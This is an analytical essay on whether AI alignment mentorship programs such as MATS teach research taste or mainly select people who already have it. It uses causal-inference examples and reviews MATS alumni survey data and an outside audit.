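# Do alignment training programs teach research taste or select for it?

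## Research taste, mentored programs and the two explanations

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may eventually outperform their makers. Much of the training happens outside university degrees, in short mentored programs. A program admits people who want to do alignment research, gives each a mentor who already does it, and supports them through a project for a few months. MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, is the largest. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is part-time and online, and has lower requirements for its project leaders.

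MATS alumni tend to do well. The program counts 631 of them, and according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Some now choose research problems for other people. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jesse Hoogland runs the research group Timaeus. Their mentors may have taught them good judgment, or may have picked people who already had it and would have done about as well elsewhere. In summer 2026 MATS made roughly one offer for every eighteen applicants, and the alumni of such a selective program could do well even if it taught them nothing.

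Transmission is a gain in research taste that a participant would not have made without the program. Selection is the admission of people who already have better taste, or who would have developed it anyway. Somebody who arrives with poor judgment and leaves with good judgment has learned something, but the program did not cause the gain if they would have learned the same thing from a doctorate or a job over the same months. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the program.

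### How a program runs

MATS began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, and DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a call for applicants on an academic mailing list, still uses that name. The nonprofit behind the program is now called MATS Research. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of application data from five cohorts, expands the acronym as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

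The main MATS program is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. Each fellow (called a "scholar" in older documents) joins a stream, which is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. On its program page for the Autumn 2026 cohort, MATS promises at least an hour a week with the mentor, plus messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with strategy and stuck projects. Fellows traditionally write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply get one.

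About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection*. Another 63 or so were put on a waiting list. A language model graded an initial screen, then scored the materials of those who passed against rubrics. About 600 people went forward to the mentors, who ranked the applicants to their own streams. The cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors was the largest MATS had planned up to then. For winter 2027, applicants to the track for experimental work took one or two standardized assessments, which MATS describes as covering research taste and technical implementation, so the program now screens applicants to that track for research taste, which it also hopes to develop.

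MATS staff wrote in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the program aims to "select and develop" researchers. They expected most of its impact to come from a small number of very promising people. Because mentors' time was scarce, they preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one.

Some streams keep selecting participants after training has begun. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of neural networks, took about 32 people into a five-week online training phase ahead of summer 2026, and only some of them were to continue to the full program. The stream keeps people who do well in those five weeks, whether they learned quickly or were already strong when they arrived.

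### What research taste is

In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) defines research taste broadly, as the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions, where there is no obvious right answer. People notice it in the choice of problem, but the definition also covers deciding which odd result deserves another week of work, which experiment would distinguish between two hypotheses, and which of a dozen findings the paper should be about.

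Gut feeling is only one part of research taste. Nanda also includes knowledge of how the systems under study work, a picture of what the field needs, and enough conviction to continue through setbacks. He is wary of conviction because, in his experience, people usually acquire it well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it. A fellow who leaves a program more confident therefore does not necessarily have better taste.

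These judgments differ in how quickly a researcher finds out whether they were right. An experiment can fail within minutes or days. Problem judgment, the part of research taste that concerns which problems are worth working on, gets the slowest feedback. It may take months or years to find out whether a problem was a good choice, so a researcher gets few chances to learn from these choices.

A fellow might spend twelve weeks testing whether a method can detect when a language model is lying. If she runs sensible controls, drops a dead end early and reports a weak result as weak, she shows taste that her mentor can see during the program. But even by the end of her extension, she may not know whether lie detection was a good use of the twelve weeks.

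MATS divides research skill slightly differently, into depth, breadth and taste. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist area, with enough coding, machine learning or mathematics to do new work in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations and research agendas, knowledge of useful results from neighboring areas, and the ability to review a literature. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* defines taste as good judgment about direction and strategy: which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and present findings, how to weigh the risk of making AI more capable, and when to drop a line of work. That is close to Nanda's definition, except that he counts some of what MATS calls depth as an ingredient of taste. He has a point, because someone who knows how a language model processes text can see that certain ideas will never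 work, and to others this looks like good instinct.

Nanda thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so improving at one facet of research taste often helps with the others. If so, a fellow who spends twelve weeks making quick experimental decisions might also get somewhat better at judging problems. But he also warns that taste often transfers poorly from other fields, so it may not transfer well between facets either. Evidence that fellows got better at designing experiments is therefore only weak evidence that they got better at judging problems.

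### How a mentor might pass it on

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which starts out performing badly and improves as it sees many varied examples. Beginners struggle because research produces examples slowly. A mentor can tell them early that an experiment won't be informative, that one anomaly is probably a bug, or that another is worth a few days of work. If testing an idea takes a month and a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, a beginner gets feedback on far more ideas than she could have tested herself.

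A beginner can also learn more from each of a mentor's verdicts. Nanda advises people to predict the mentor's answer and reasoning before asking. A wrong prediction points to something the mentor knew and she didn't, which she can then find out. He also recommends restating the mentor's argument in one's own words and asking what is missing, which he considers one of his most effective ways of learning from people. Over time, the beginner learns which questions the mentor usually asks and can ask them about her own ideas when the mentor isn't there.

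The mechanism is plausible but limited. A mentor's verdict is an opinion about how the research will turn out, so the method would pass on the mentor's blind spots as readily as their insights. Contact time is also short, since an hour a week for twelve weeks is only twelve hours, though many mentors give more.

The streams for autumn 2026 varied a lot in who chose the research problem. The mentors of a stream on scheming (AI systems that covertly work against their overseers) set the general direction, and a cybersecurity stream assigned the project but let fellows choose their tactics. Anthropic's mentors pitched projects, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating a preference. One biosecurity mentor gave the fellow wide latitude to devise a project, subject to agreement. When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter said they had total control over their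 research direction, and another quarter said they had worked on a project that came from a list or that their mentor assigned.

A fellow with an assigned project gets weeks of practice at running experiments but very little at picking problems, though she does see one example of what an experienced researcher thought worth doing. Some mentors have instead told their scholars to worry less about output and change direction often, specifically to develop taste. If programs teach scholars to judge problems at all, they seem more likely to do so in those mentors' streams.

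### Three positions

Nanda holds that talent matters but that taste is largely learned. He has mentored some fifty junior researchers, but he also selects the people he mentors, and he calls taste a key differentiator that he looks for. Even if people learn taste, they may not learn it from the program. If taste grows with research experience of almost any kind, a strong applicant whom MATS rejected would also have been acquiring it that year, perhaps more slowly, in a laboratory or a doctoral program.

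Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, argues that becoming a competent researcher takes a long time and often requires working closely with one of a small number of mentors, who pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. In his account, MATS mainly accelerates people who might have entered the field regardless, so that they reach the same position sooner. Only 13% of the winter 2023-24 scholars expected that without MATS they would have spent the season doing alignment research under a mentor, which gives some support to the idea that fellows would otherwise have lacked one.

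But Kidd also acknowledges the role of selection. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average than those with less. He said of the most gifted that "our main job is just to get out of their way". If those few people account for most of what MATS achieves, as its staff expect, then its best-known successes may provide the least evidence of teaching.

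Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who came to the field from outside, is more suspicious. After auditing 17 talent programs in 2026, she suggested that MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". She cited the 30% of surveyed alumni who would have taken part without a stipend, and reasoned that people that motivated would probably have entered alignment research on their own. This argument works better for careers than for taste, because willingness to work unpaid is weak evidence that somebody picks good problems.

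All three could be right. Taste might be learnable, MATS might speed up the learning, and the published record might still mostly reflect who got in.

### What else a program gives, and who needs to know

An alumnus can also do well after MATS without any change in taste. The program may have improved their coding or mathematics. It may also have introduced them to useful contacts, and alumni report that connections with peers had the largest effect on them years later. MATS also gives them credibility. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the program tries to provide this through a senior researcher's reference, a place won in a demanding selection process and, with luck, a paper. A career gain that comes from being admitted, regardless of what the person learned, is a credential effect.

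These benefits can later improve someone's taste, which makes them hard to classify. Suppose the credential gets someone a job on an excellent team, and two years there sharpen her judgment. She would not have had that gain without the program, so it counts as transmission, even though no MATS mentor taught her any of it.

Funders have put at least $70 million into AI safety talent programs, and how they should spend the next million depends on which explanation is right. If mentors teach taste, funding more mentors and more places should produce better researchers. If the programs mostly select for it, a funder could get the same researchers for less money by running the admission tests and giving grants directly to whoever passes, though finding good people is itself a service that employers would pay for. Admissions would also differ, because a program that teaches taste should look for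 the applicants who would gain the most from it, who may not be the ones with the highest scores.

Mentoring takes time from mentors' own research. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more scholar would have slowed their own projects. Giving up that time is reasonable if mentoring improves a scholar's judgment, but hard to justify if it only produces a reference letter.

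The answer affects what the roughly two thousand people MATS rejected in summer 2026 might do next. If the program's value comes from selecting people with research taste, they have missed a credential and some contacts, but their judgment will develop much as it would have in the program. They would do well to find a mentor elsewhere if its value comes from teaching taste, because they have then missed the training itself.

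## How selection alone can look like teaching

The applicants a program admits probably differ from those it rejects even before the program begins, since it picks them for their promise. If we compare alumni with rejected applicants to check whether the program teaches research taste, part of the gap may therefore come from admissions. Simple arithmetic shows how large that part can be.

### Two possible outcomes for each person

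Each applicant could have one of two levels of taste a year from now, depending on whether she takes part in the program. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the program's effect on her. Only one of the two happens, so researchers compare group averages instead.

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* uses hospitals to show how selection can distort a comparison. In a 2005 US survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. It's much more likely that people who go to hospital were less healthy to begin with than that hospitals made them sicker. Selection makes hospitals look worse than they are in this comparison, and it makes a program that picks strong applicants look better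 than it is.

Call the fellows' average taste after the program *A*, and the average of the rejected applicants *C*. A researcher could in principle measure both. Call the average that the same fellows would have reached without the program *B*. Subtracting *B* and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged:

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

*A* − *B* is the program's effect on the people who took part. *B* − *C* is the difference the two groups would have shown without the program, which economists call selection bias ("bias" here doesn't mean unfairness). *B* is the counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. A gap of 1.5 could come entirely from teaching or entirely from selection. The program could even have made its fellows slightly worse, if admissions had picked people who were far enough ahead. Surveying more alumni won't settle this, because a larger sample makes the estimate of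 *A* more precise but provides no information about *B*.

### A program that teaches nothing

Suppose research taste could be expressed as a number, and that among applicants it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The program can't observe taste directly, so it uses an admission score, which is taste plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The noise comes from things like a tired grader or a test question that happened to suit the applicant. The program admits applicants with the top 10% of scores.

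The cutoff is a score of 1.81, and admitted applicants average 2.48. Taste and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the best guess at an applicant's taste is half their score. Admitted applicants therefore have an average taste of 1.24 and rejected ones −0.14, a gap of 1.38 standard deviations before any teaching. The average admitted applicant has better taste than about 89% of all applicants.

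This admissions process isn't even very good. One fellow in twenty has below-average taste, and the program rejects slightly more than half of the applicants in the top tenth for taste. The gap would be larger if the score were less noisy or the program were more selective. At one offer for every eighteen applicants, roughly the MATS rate in summer 2026, the gap would be 1.51.

Now suppose that the program does teach, and adds 0.2 to the taste of everyone it admits.

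| Group | Average taste if the program teaches nothing | Average taste if it adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted applicants | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| All rejected applicants | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| **Gap** | **1.38** | **1.58** |
| Applicants just above the cutoff | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Applicants just below the cutoff | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| **Gap at the cutoff** | **0** | **0.20** |

Selection accounts for 87% of the 1.58 gap. A funder who credited the program with the whole gap would overestimate its effect almost eightfold.

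Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff measures the program's true effect, provided they scored very close to it. Those just above 1.81 and the near-miss applicants just below it had the same expected taste, 0.91, before the program started. Only the first group got in, so any later difference in average taste comes from the program. Researchers call this design a regression discontinuity. If the groups included everyone within a quarter of a point of the cutoff, they would differ by about 0.12 in taste before the program, which is more than half of the true effect. Researchers therefore usually fit a line or curve to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the two at the cutoff.

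The result applies to people near the cutoff, which is a limitation because MATS staff expect most of the program's impact to come from a few exceptional fellows. But in the example, about a third of applicants at the cutoff have better taste than the average fellow and scored lower only because they had less luck.

A pattern like this occurs in Boston's selective public schools, which admit pupils by grades and an entrance exam. *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2012) found that pupils at the most selective school had classmates whose earlier math scores were about 1.5 standard deviations above those in ordinary Boston schools. At each school's cutoff, getting in gave a pupil classmates who were about half a standard deviation stronger. Yet pupils who just got in did hardly any better on later tests than those who just missed. Their tenth-grade English scores rose,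 but their English scores in earlier grades fell somewhat, and the overall effect was close to zero. The result was similar for pupils with very strong earlier records who landed near the cutoff by chance.

Some selective schools do raise scores, according to studies from Romania and from Trinidad and Tobago that Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues cite. In Boston, most pupils who narrowly missed the top school went to the next most selective one, so that comparison was between two selective schools. Similarly, if many applicants who narrowly miss getting into MATS join another mentored program, the gap at the cutoff will measure how much better MATS is than the alternative, and could be close to zero even if both teach a lot.

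Another way to deal with selection is to compare people who all got in. Gladwell (2005), in *Getting In*, describes a study by the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger of students accepted by a selective college, some of whom chose to go somewhere less selective. Those who went to the selective college earned no more later on, except those from the poorest families. Ge, Isaac and Miller (2018), in *Elite Schools and Opting In*, took a similar approach and also found that the advantage disappeared for men. An alignment program could compare its fellows with people who declined its offer, although those people may well have declined because they had already found good research jobs.

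### Why fellows can seem to get worse

A program might leave out the rejected applicants and compare its fellows' admission scores with their scores on an equivalent test at the end. The fellows averaged 2.48 at admission. Half of that was taste and half was luck, because the program picked people partly for having been lucky. Their luck doesn't carry over to the new test, so if they learned nothing, their average will halve to 1.24 even though nobody's judgment has declined.

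This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton first described after noticing that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Someone's expected distance above average on a second measurement is their distance above average on the first, multiplied by the correlation between the two and by the ratio of their spreads. Two admission tests in the example would correlate at 0.5 and have equal spreads, so an average of 2.48 on the first would shrink to 1.24 on the second. If the program had added its 0.2, the fellows would average 1.44 on the second test, and a program that worked would appear to have lowered their scores by more than a point.

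Adding the rejected applicants as a comparison group doesn't help if their admission scores are also their only baseline. They were slightly unlucky on average, so their average score would rise from −0.28 to −0.14 without any help. Comparing that rise with the fellows' fall makes a program with no effect appear to lower scores by 1.38 points. The remedy is to give everyone a new test once the admission decisions are final and use that as the baseline.

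When a program picks people for doing badly, regression to the mean makes it look more effective than it is. If a health plan enrolls the patients who had the highest costs last year, their costs will usually fall whatever the plan does. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that evaluators easily mistake such changes for a program effect when they have no equivalent comparison group. Mentors could make the same mistake within a cohort. If a mentor steps in after a fellow has had a terrible month, the next month will often be better, and some of that improvement would have happened without her.

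### Why admission scores can seem not to matter

If a program's admission scores barely predict which fellows turn out to have the best judgment, that doesn't show that the program, rather than admissions, produced the fellows' success. The same pattern appears in the example, which involves no teaching.

Score and taste correlate at 0.71 among all applicants but at only 0.38 among the fellows who were admitted. The score therefore accounts for half of the variation in taste among applicants, but only about a seventh among fellows. The scoring itself is no less accurate, but admission removed everyone with a low score, so the remaining scores are bunched together while taste still varies a good deal. This weakening of the correlation is called range restriction.

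Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, studied this problem after a dispute about physics admissions. Astronomers who had won competitive postdoctoral fellowships had widely varying scores on the physics entrance test, and some people concluded that the test predicted nothing. Small simulated students whose performance depended on two unrelated traits, which he labeled test score and research experience. Each accounted for a quarter of the variation in performance, and the simulated programs admitted 23% of the students. Both traits predicted performance less well among admitted students than in the full pool. In one version, the programs selected students on the sum of the two traits, with test scores weighted twice as heavily as experience. Test scores then had no significant correlation with performance among all admitted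 students, and a negative correlation in the weaker half, because the programs had relied on scores so heavily that they let in people with very little experience.

Small also found that the two traits became negatively correlated among the admitted students, because anyone weak in one had to be strong in the other to get in. Suppose the noise in the running example is ease in interviews, which is unrelated to taste among applicants. Among fellows, the two would correlate at −0.71. A mentor might correctly notice that the smoothest talkers in her cohort had the worst judgment, but she would be wrong to conclude that this is true of people in general.

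The correlations were also weaker than in the full pool when Small admitted everyone and then looked only at the top 5%, 2% or 1% by performance. So if some of a program's most famous alumni had unimpressive applications, that is poor evidence that the program caused their success. Range restriction will also weaken any correlation MATS finds between its rubric scores and its fellows' later work.

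### Better careers without better taste

Even a perfect comparison at the cutoff measures only the program's effect on the outcome the researcher chose. If that outcome is getting a job, the program may have raised participants' chances of getting one without improving their taste.

Suppose the program in the example teaches nothing, but employers treat a place in it as worth half a point of taste. At the cutoff, they would rate the fellow at 1.41 and the near-miss applicant at 0.91, although the two have the same judgment. The fellow would get more interviews and better offers. The program would have caused that difference, but entirely through its value as a credential. Contacts and better coding could also give fellows an advantage without improving their taste. If a program gets people their first research job a year sooner, its fellows will look more successful than the near-miss applicants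 after eighteen months, but perhaps no different after five years.

Winning a research grant can advance a scientist's career without raising their measured output. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant for recent PhDs with a hard cutoff in reviewers' scores. Of the applicants just above the cutoff, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. The narrow winners were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). But publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff, either before or after the award. Part of the career gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners.

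The size of that effect may be unusual. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across fourteen funding programs in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers got later funding, a difference that could easily be chance. They too concluded that the advantage came mostly from winners applying again more often.

A British study found a similar pattern. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council with about as many finalists who lost. Winners brought in more research money afterward, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations. The one exception was that women who won got more citations than women who lost. The study adjusted for differences such as age, earlier funding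 and publication record, but it could not rule out differences that the council's reviewers noticed and the data did not record.

These grants gave people money and time, and a mentored program might improve their work in ways a grant does not. Publication and citation counts are also crude, since a researcher could become better at choosing problems without publishing more. Still, the Dutch study makes it hard to treat a career gain, even a causal one, as evidence of better research.

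Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, isolated the effect of a credential by counting citations to papers that scientists had published before becoming Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious US appointment. The appointment could not have improved those papers, yet citations to them rose slightly for a short time. The increase was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had relatively low status. Both conditions apply to a newcomer to alignment research, so a credential may matter more for MATS fellows than it did for most of these scientists.

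### What each explanation predicts

A program can both teach research taste and select for it. The program in the example does both, and selection accounts for the larger part of the gap. But a program that only selects should produce different evidence from one that also teaches.

If a program teaches taste, people just above its cutoff should later do better than near-miss applicants on a measure of taste, such as a set of research decisions that graders score without knowing who took part in the program. If it only selects, the two groups should score the same. If the people admitted are more likely to get jobs but don't score higher, that would suggest the program gave them credentials, contacts or speed. A difference in scores at the end of the program would mostly reflect the mentoring, while a difference two years later would also reflect what fellows had learned in jobs the program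 helped them get.

A program that teaches taste should also make its fellows improve more than similar people who did not take part. If a year of almost any research work adds 0.3 to a person's taste, fellows will go from 1.24 to 1.54 even if the program adds nothing. Comparing their growth with that of rejected applicants would remove this shared gain, provided both groups would have grown at the same rate without the program.

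Fellows might have improved faster than rejected applicants even without the program. A stream that keeps the people who do best in a five-week trial may be picking fast learners. Fellows might then gain 0.4 in a year and rejected applicants 0.2, with the whole difference due to the kind of people they are. *Estimation of Causal Effects*, a review chapter on causal inference, distinguishes this problem from the possibility that the treatment helps some people more than others. For example, mentoring might add 0.2 for fast learners but only 0.05 for the rejected applicants. The teaching would then have a real effect, but its size would depend on who was selected, and a funder who paid for twice as many places would get less than twice the benefit. Applicants close to the cutoff should be about equally fast learners on average, which is another reason to compare growth there.

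After twelve weeks with a mentor, a fellow may judge problems much as the mentor does, which might be a sign of teaching. But she probably applied to that stream because she already liked the mentor's problems, and the mentor may have ranked her highly because her application showed the same instincts. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Ian may have been copying him, or they may have become friends because both love thrills. They proved that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom people connect with and how they behave, observational data cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions.

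Testing fellows' judgment at the start doesn't solve this, because the unrecorded trait can go on shaping their choices afterward. A one-way pattern, in which fellows' views predictably follow their mentors' but not the reverse, wouldn't prove teaching either. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and one-way patterns of this kind still appeared. One condition was that the apparent influencers differed systematically from the people they seemed to influence, as mentors surely do from fellows.

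Assigning mentors at random would break the link between fellows' existing tastes and those of their mentors. If fellows then came to resemble their own mentor more than the other mentors they could have had, prior similarity could not explain it. They might still be copying the mentor's mistakes along with the good judgment, so graders would also have to check whether their decisions had improved. MATS mentors choose from the people who applied to their own streams, so most resemblance between its fellows and their mentors is hard to interpret. The best opportunity for random assignment would be with applicants whom two mentors both wanted, if staff were willing to do it.

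## What alumni report about themselves

Programs have mostly tried to learn what fellows would have done without them by asking the fellows. MATS surveys each cohort at the start and end of the program and contacts alumni again months or years later. Most of those who reply say the program helped them. Their answers are much less useful for determining whether it taught research taste or selected for it, partly because selection can affect the answers.

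### Early ratings of research taste

The oldest detailed figures come from summer 2023, when MATS had 60 scholars. At the end of the program, MATS asked them to rate how much it had improved their ability to "independently iterate on research direction", from 1 (no change) to 10 (a significant increase). The average rating was 6.9. The average was 5.9 for developing a theory of change, an account of how a piece of research would make AI safer.

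In winter 2023-24, MATS had scholars rate their research taste from 1 to 10 at the start of the program and again at the end, without seeing their first answers. Scholars at 1 need a lot of guidance, those at 5 can tell when they are stuck but may not find a good way forward, those at 8 can usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone, and those at 10 could lead a research team. The average rating rose by 1.35 points.

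| Skill | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (technical skill) | 7.2 out of 10 for improvement | +1.53 |
| Breadth (knowledge of research agendas) | +1.75 | +1.93 |
| Taste (research direction) | 6.9 out of 10 for improvement | +1.35 |
| Theory of change | 5.9 out of 10 for improvement | +1.25 |

A gain of 1.35 is nearly half the distance from 5 to 8, which would be impressive after ten weeks if the ratings were accurate. Taste rose less than depth or breadth, perhaps because it takes longer to learn. But the gap between taste and depth was only 0.18 points in a cohort of 63 people, so it could easily be chance.

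In summer 2023, MATS asked scholars to compare their technical improvement with what they would have achieved in their "counterfactual summer", but it did not ask for that comparison when it asked about research direction. A scholar could therefore truthfully report a large gain in taste even if she would have gained just as much doing research elsewhere that summer. The winter ratings have the same limitation, because they record only the change between two dates.

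Neither cohort rated problem judgment separately. The winter taste scale covered updating proposals, noticing confusion and abandoning unproductive directions, all of which a scholar can practice on an assigned project. The theory-of-change question comes closer, because it concerns why the work would matter. It showed the smallest gain of the four in winter and scored a point below the other taste question in summer.

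### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. The program was younger and smaller when these alumni attended, but Ryan Kidd was still citing the results in 2026.

Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently). The share among all alumni would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. MATS said it was looking up where the others worked, since that information is usually public, but it had no similar way to look up their research taste.

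About 49 respondents (68%) had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS also reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The 78% is presumably a share of those who had published, since it is larger than 68%.

The 78% figure combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, so it leaves MATS's effect on publications very uncertain. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication would not have existed without MATS, and "probably" means an 80% chance. MATS would then be responsible for about 16% of the publications if every answer in the 78% was "possibly", and about 62% if every answer was "probably".

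The question also doesn't cover what scholars would have produced instead of the publication. A scholar who spent ten weeks on a mentor's project would almost certainly not have written that particular paper otherwise, but she might have written a different one that was as good or better. Her answer can be honest and still overstate how much research MATS added.

Far fewer people said that MATS had sped up their publication: 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. This fits poorly with Kidd's view that MATS mainly accelerates people, though alumni who thought their paper wouldn't have existed without MATS may have seen no point in adding that it came sooner. Respondents could also give answers that are hard to reconcile. One alumnus who had organized two conferences reported that they probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up both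 by less than six months and by more. The answers may have referred to different conferences.

Only 8% said the program had made their publication "much higher" in quality. Of the publication questions, this one came closest to measuring taste, although a mentor's edits can improve a paper without improving its author's judgment.

Among alumni who had got past the first round of a job application since MATS, 49% said the program had helped by increasing their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had helped by giving them career capital that employers could recognize. The same person could have gained both. Only 8% said it had contributed nothing.

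A few written comments describe something more like taste being passed on. One alumnus said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentorship. Another had gained a better picture of the field from seminars, peers, other mentors and parties, and found it hard to credit anyone in particular. Overall, 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. If peers also pass on taste, a study of mentors alone would miss some of what the program teaches.

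Some alumni reported downsides to the program. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Alumni with bad experiences may have been less inclined to answer a survey from MATS, so such experiences could be more common among alumni than among respondents.

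### The 2025 survey

Response rates remained a problem in the next follow-up. MATS accepted 36 scholars into its spring 2024 extension. It heard from 16 when the extension ended and from 18 about five months later.

MATS's latest published alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it invited applications for summer 2026, so a little over a quarter of them may have replied. MATS warns that the respondents chose to take part and that engaged, successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. It analyzed the 106 respondents whose most recent cohort was summer 2023 or later. Only ten of these had most recently attended the winter 2023-24 program or its extension, out of a cohort of 63, and all ten had published since.

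MATS also asked how the program had helped. Respondents cited an increase in research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). Six gave another answer.

Skill is the most common single answer in MATS's table, although its commentary concludes that connections and validation dominate and that alumni named skill less often. That conclusion holds only if mentions of the résumé, connections and reference are added together, which gives 75. Those mentions could come from anywhere between 30 and 75 people, depending on how many chose more than one of the three. An analyst could make skill look more important in the same way, by splitting it into coding, experimental design and taste and adding up the mentions.

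Taste was not one of the options. An alumnus whose mentor had taught her to recognize a good problem would probably have chosen "research/technical skill", as would someone who had learned to train models faster. So the 32 mentions could include a lot of taste learned from mentors or almost none. MATS suggests treating the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact. That is sensible for careers, but the survey has no figure for taste that could serve as a bound.

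### The audit and the replies

Other programs have published less. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programs, using AI to find their claims and then checking every figure against the programs' own pages. None had published a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Any program that mentioned what would have happened without it had simply asked participants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had specified which outcomes it would measure before a cohort began.

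A percentage can be almost impossible to interpret without those details. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, said that 25% of its graduates got impactful roles within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted. Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most transparent programs in the audit, but criticized it for combining "possibly" and "probably" and for having no comparison group.

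She suspected a selection effect because 30% of alumni said in the 2024 survey that they would have joined unpaid. But when MATS asked some earlier alumni why they would have accepted so little money, they often gave practical reasons. Some had savings or a job to return to, and some pointed out that MATS also provided housing, food and an office. Someone who would accept those benefits without a salary might not have been able to spend the same months doing research alone. The alumni were also answering after the program, when they already knew what it had been worth to them.

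Kidd, who became chief executive of MATS in 2026, replied that the program's main aim is speed, and that the strong applicants it picks would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option. This is a good reason to think MATS was the best option most fellows had. But it doesn't show how much better MATS was than their second choice, and the program's effect depends on that difference.

Kidd also cited two founders. Marius Hobbhahn had said that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. According to Kidd, the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results, and MATS was working on its own updated analysis.

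The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps, to publish an impact assessment it had used in a funding application. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni. It reported a response rate and the full cost per outcome, and it tried to estimate results for alumni who hadn't replied. It had no comparison group but said it aimed to include one for its next cohort.

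### Why people misjudge their own counterfactual

To judge how much a program helped them, alumni have to guess what would have happened without it. Research on job training suggests that participants do this badly. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) used data from an experimental evaluation of training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. It found no relationship between participants' opinions of how much the training had helped and statistical estimates of its impact.

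Participants' opinions varied with how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterward and how much their situation had changed since before the program. None of these is the program's effect, though they are natural things to consider. Someone who would have found a good job anyway can credit the training for her new salary.

MATS alumni may be better at this than the trainees were. Many of them think about counterfactuals professionally, and they have often seen what happened to friends who were rejected. But if they judge the program in a similar way, selection will inflate their answers. In the earlier example of a program that teaches nothing, the average fellow still has better taste than about 89% of applicants. She will probably do well afterward, and if she infers the program's effect from her own success, she may sincerely credit the program even when asked about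 the counterfactual.

Even simple estimates can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In winter 2023-24, MATS asked scholars about their meetings with research managers in two ways that it considered functionally similar. The median answer to one question was that the meetings had helped scholars accomplish 10% more. The median answer to the other was ten extra productive hours over ten weeks, or one hour per week, which is 2.5% of a forty-hour week. Some of the difference may be real, since a meeting can improve what people work on as well as how long they work. But estimating the benefit of a weekly meeting is much easier than estimating how your judgment would have developed in a different job.

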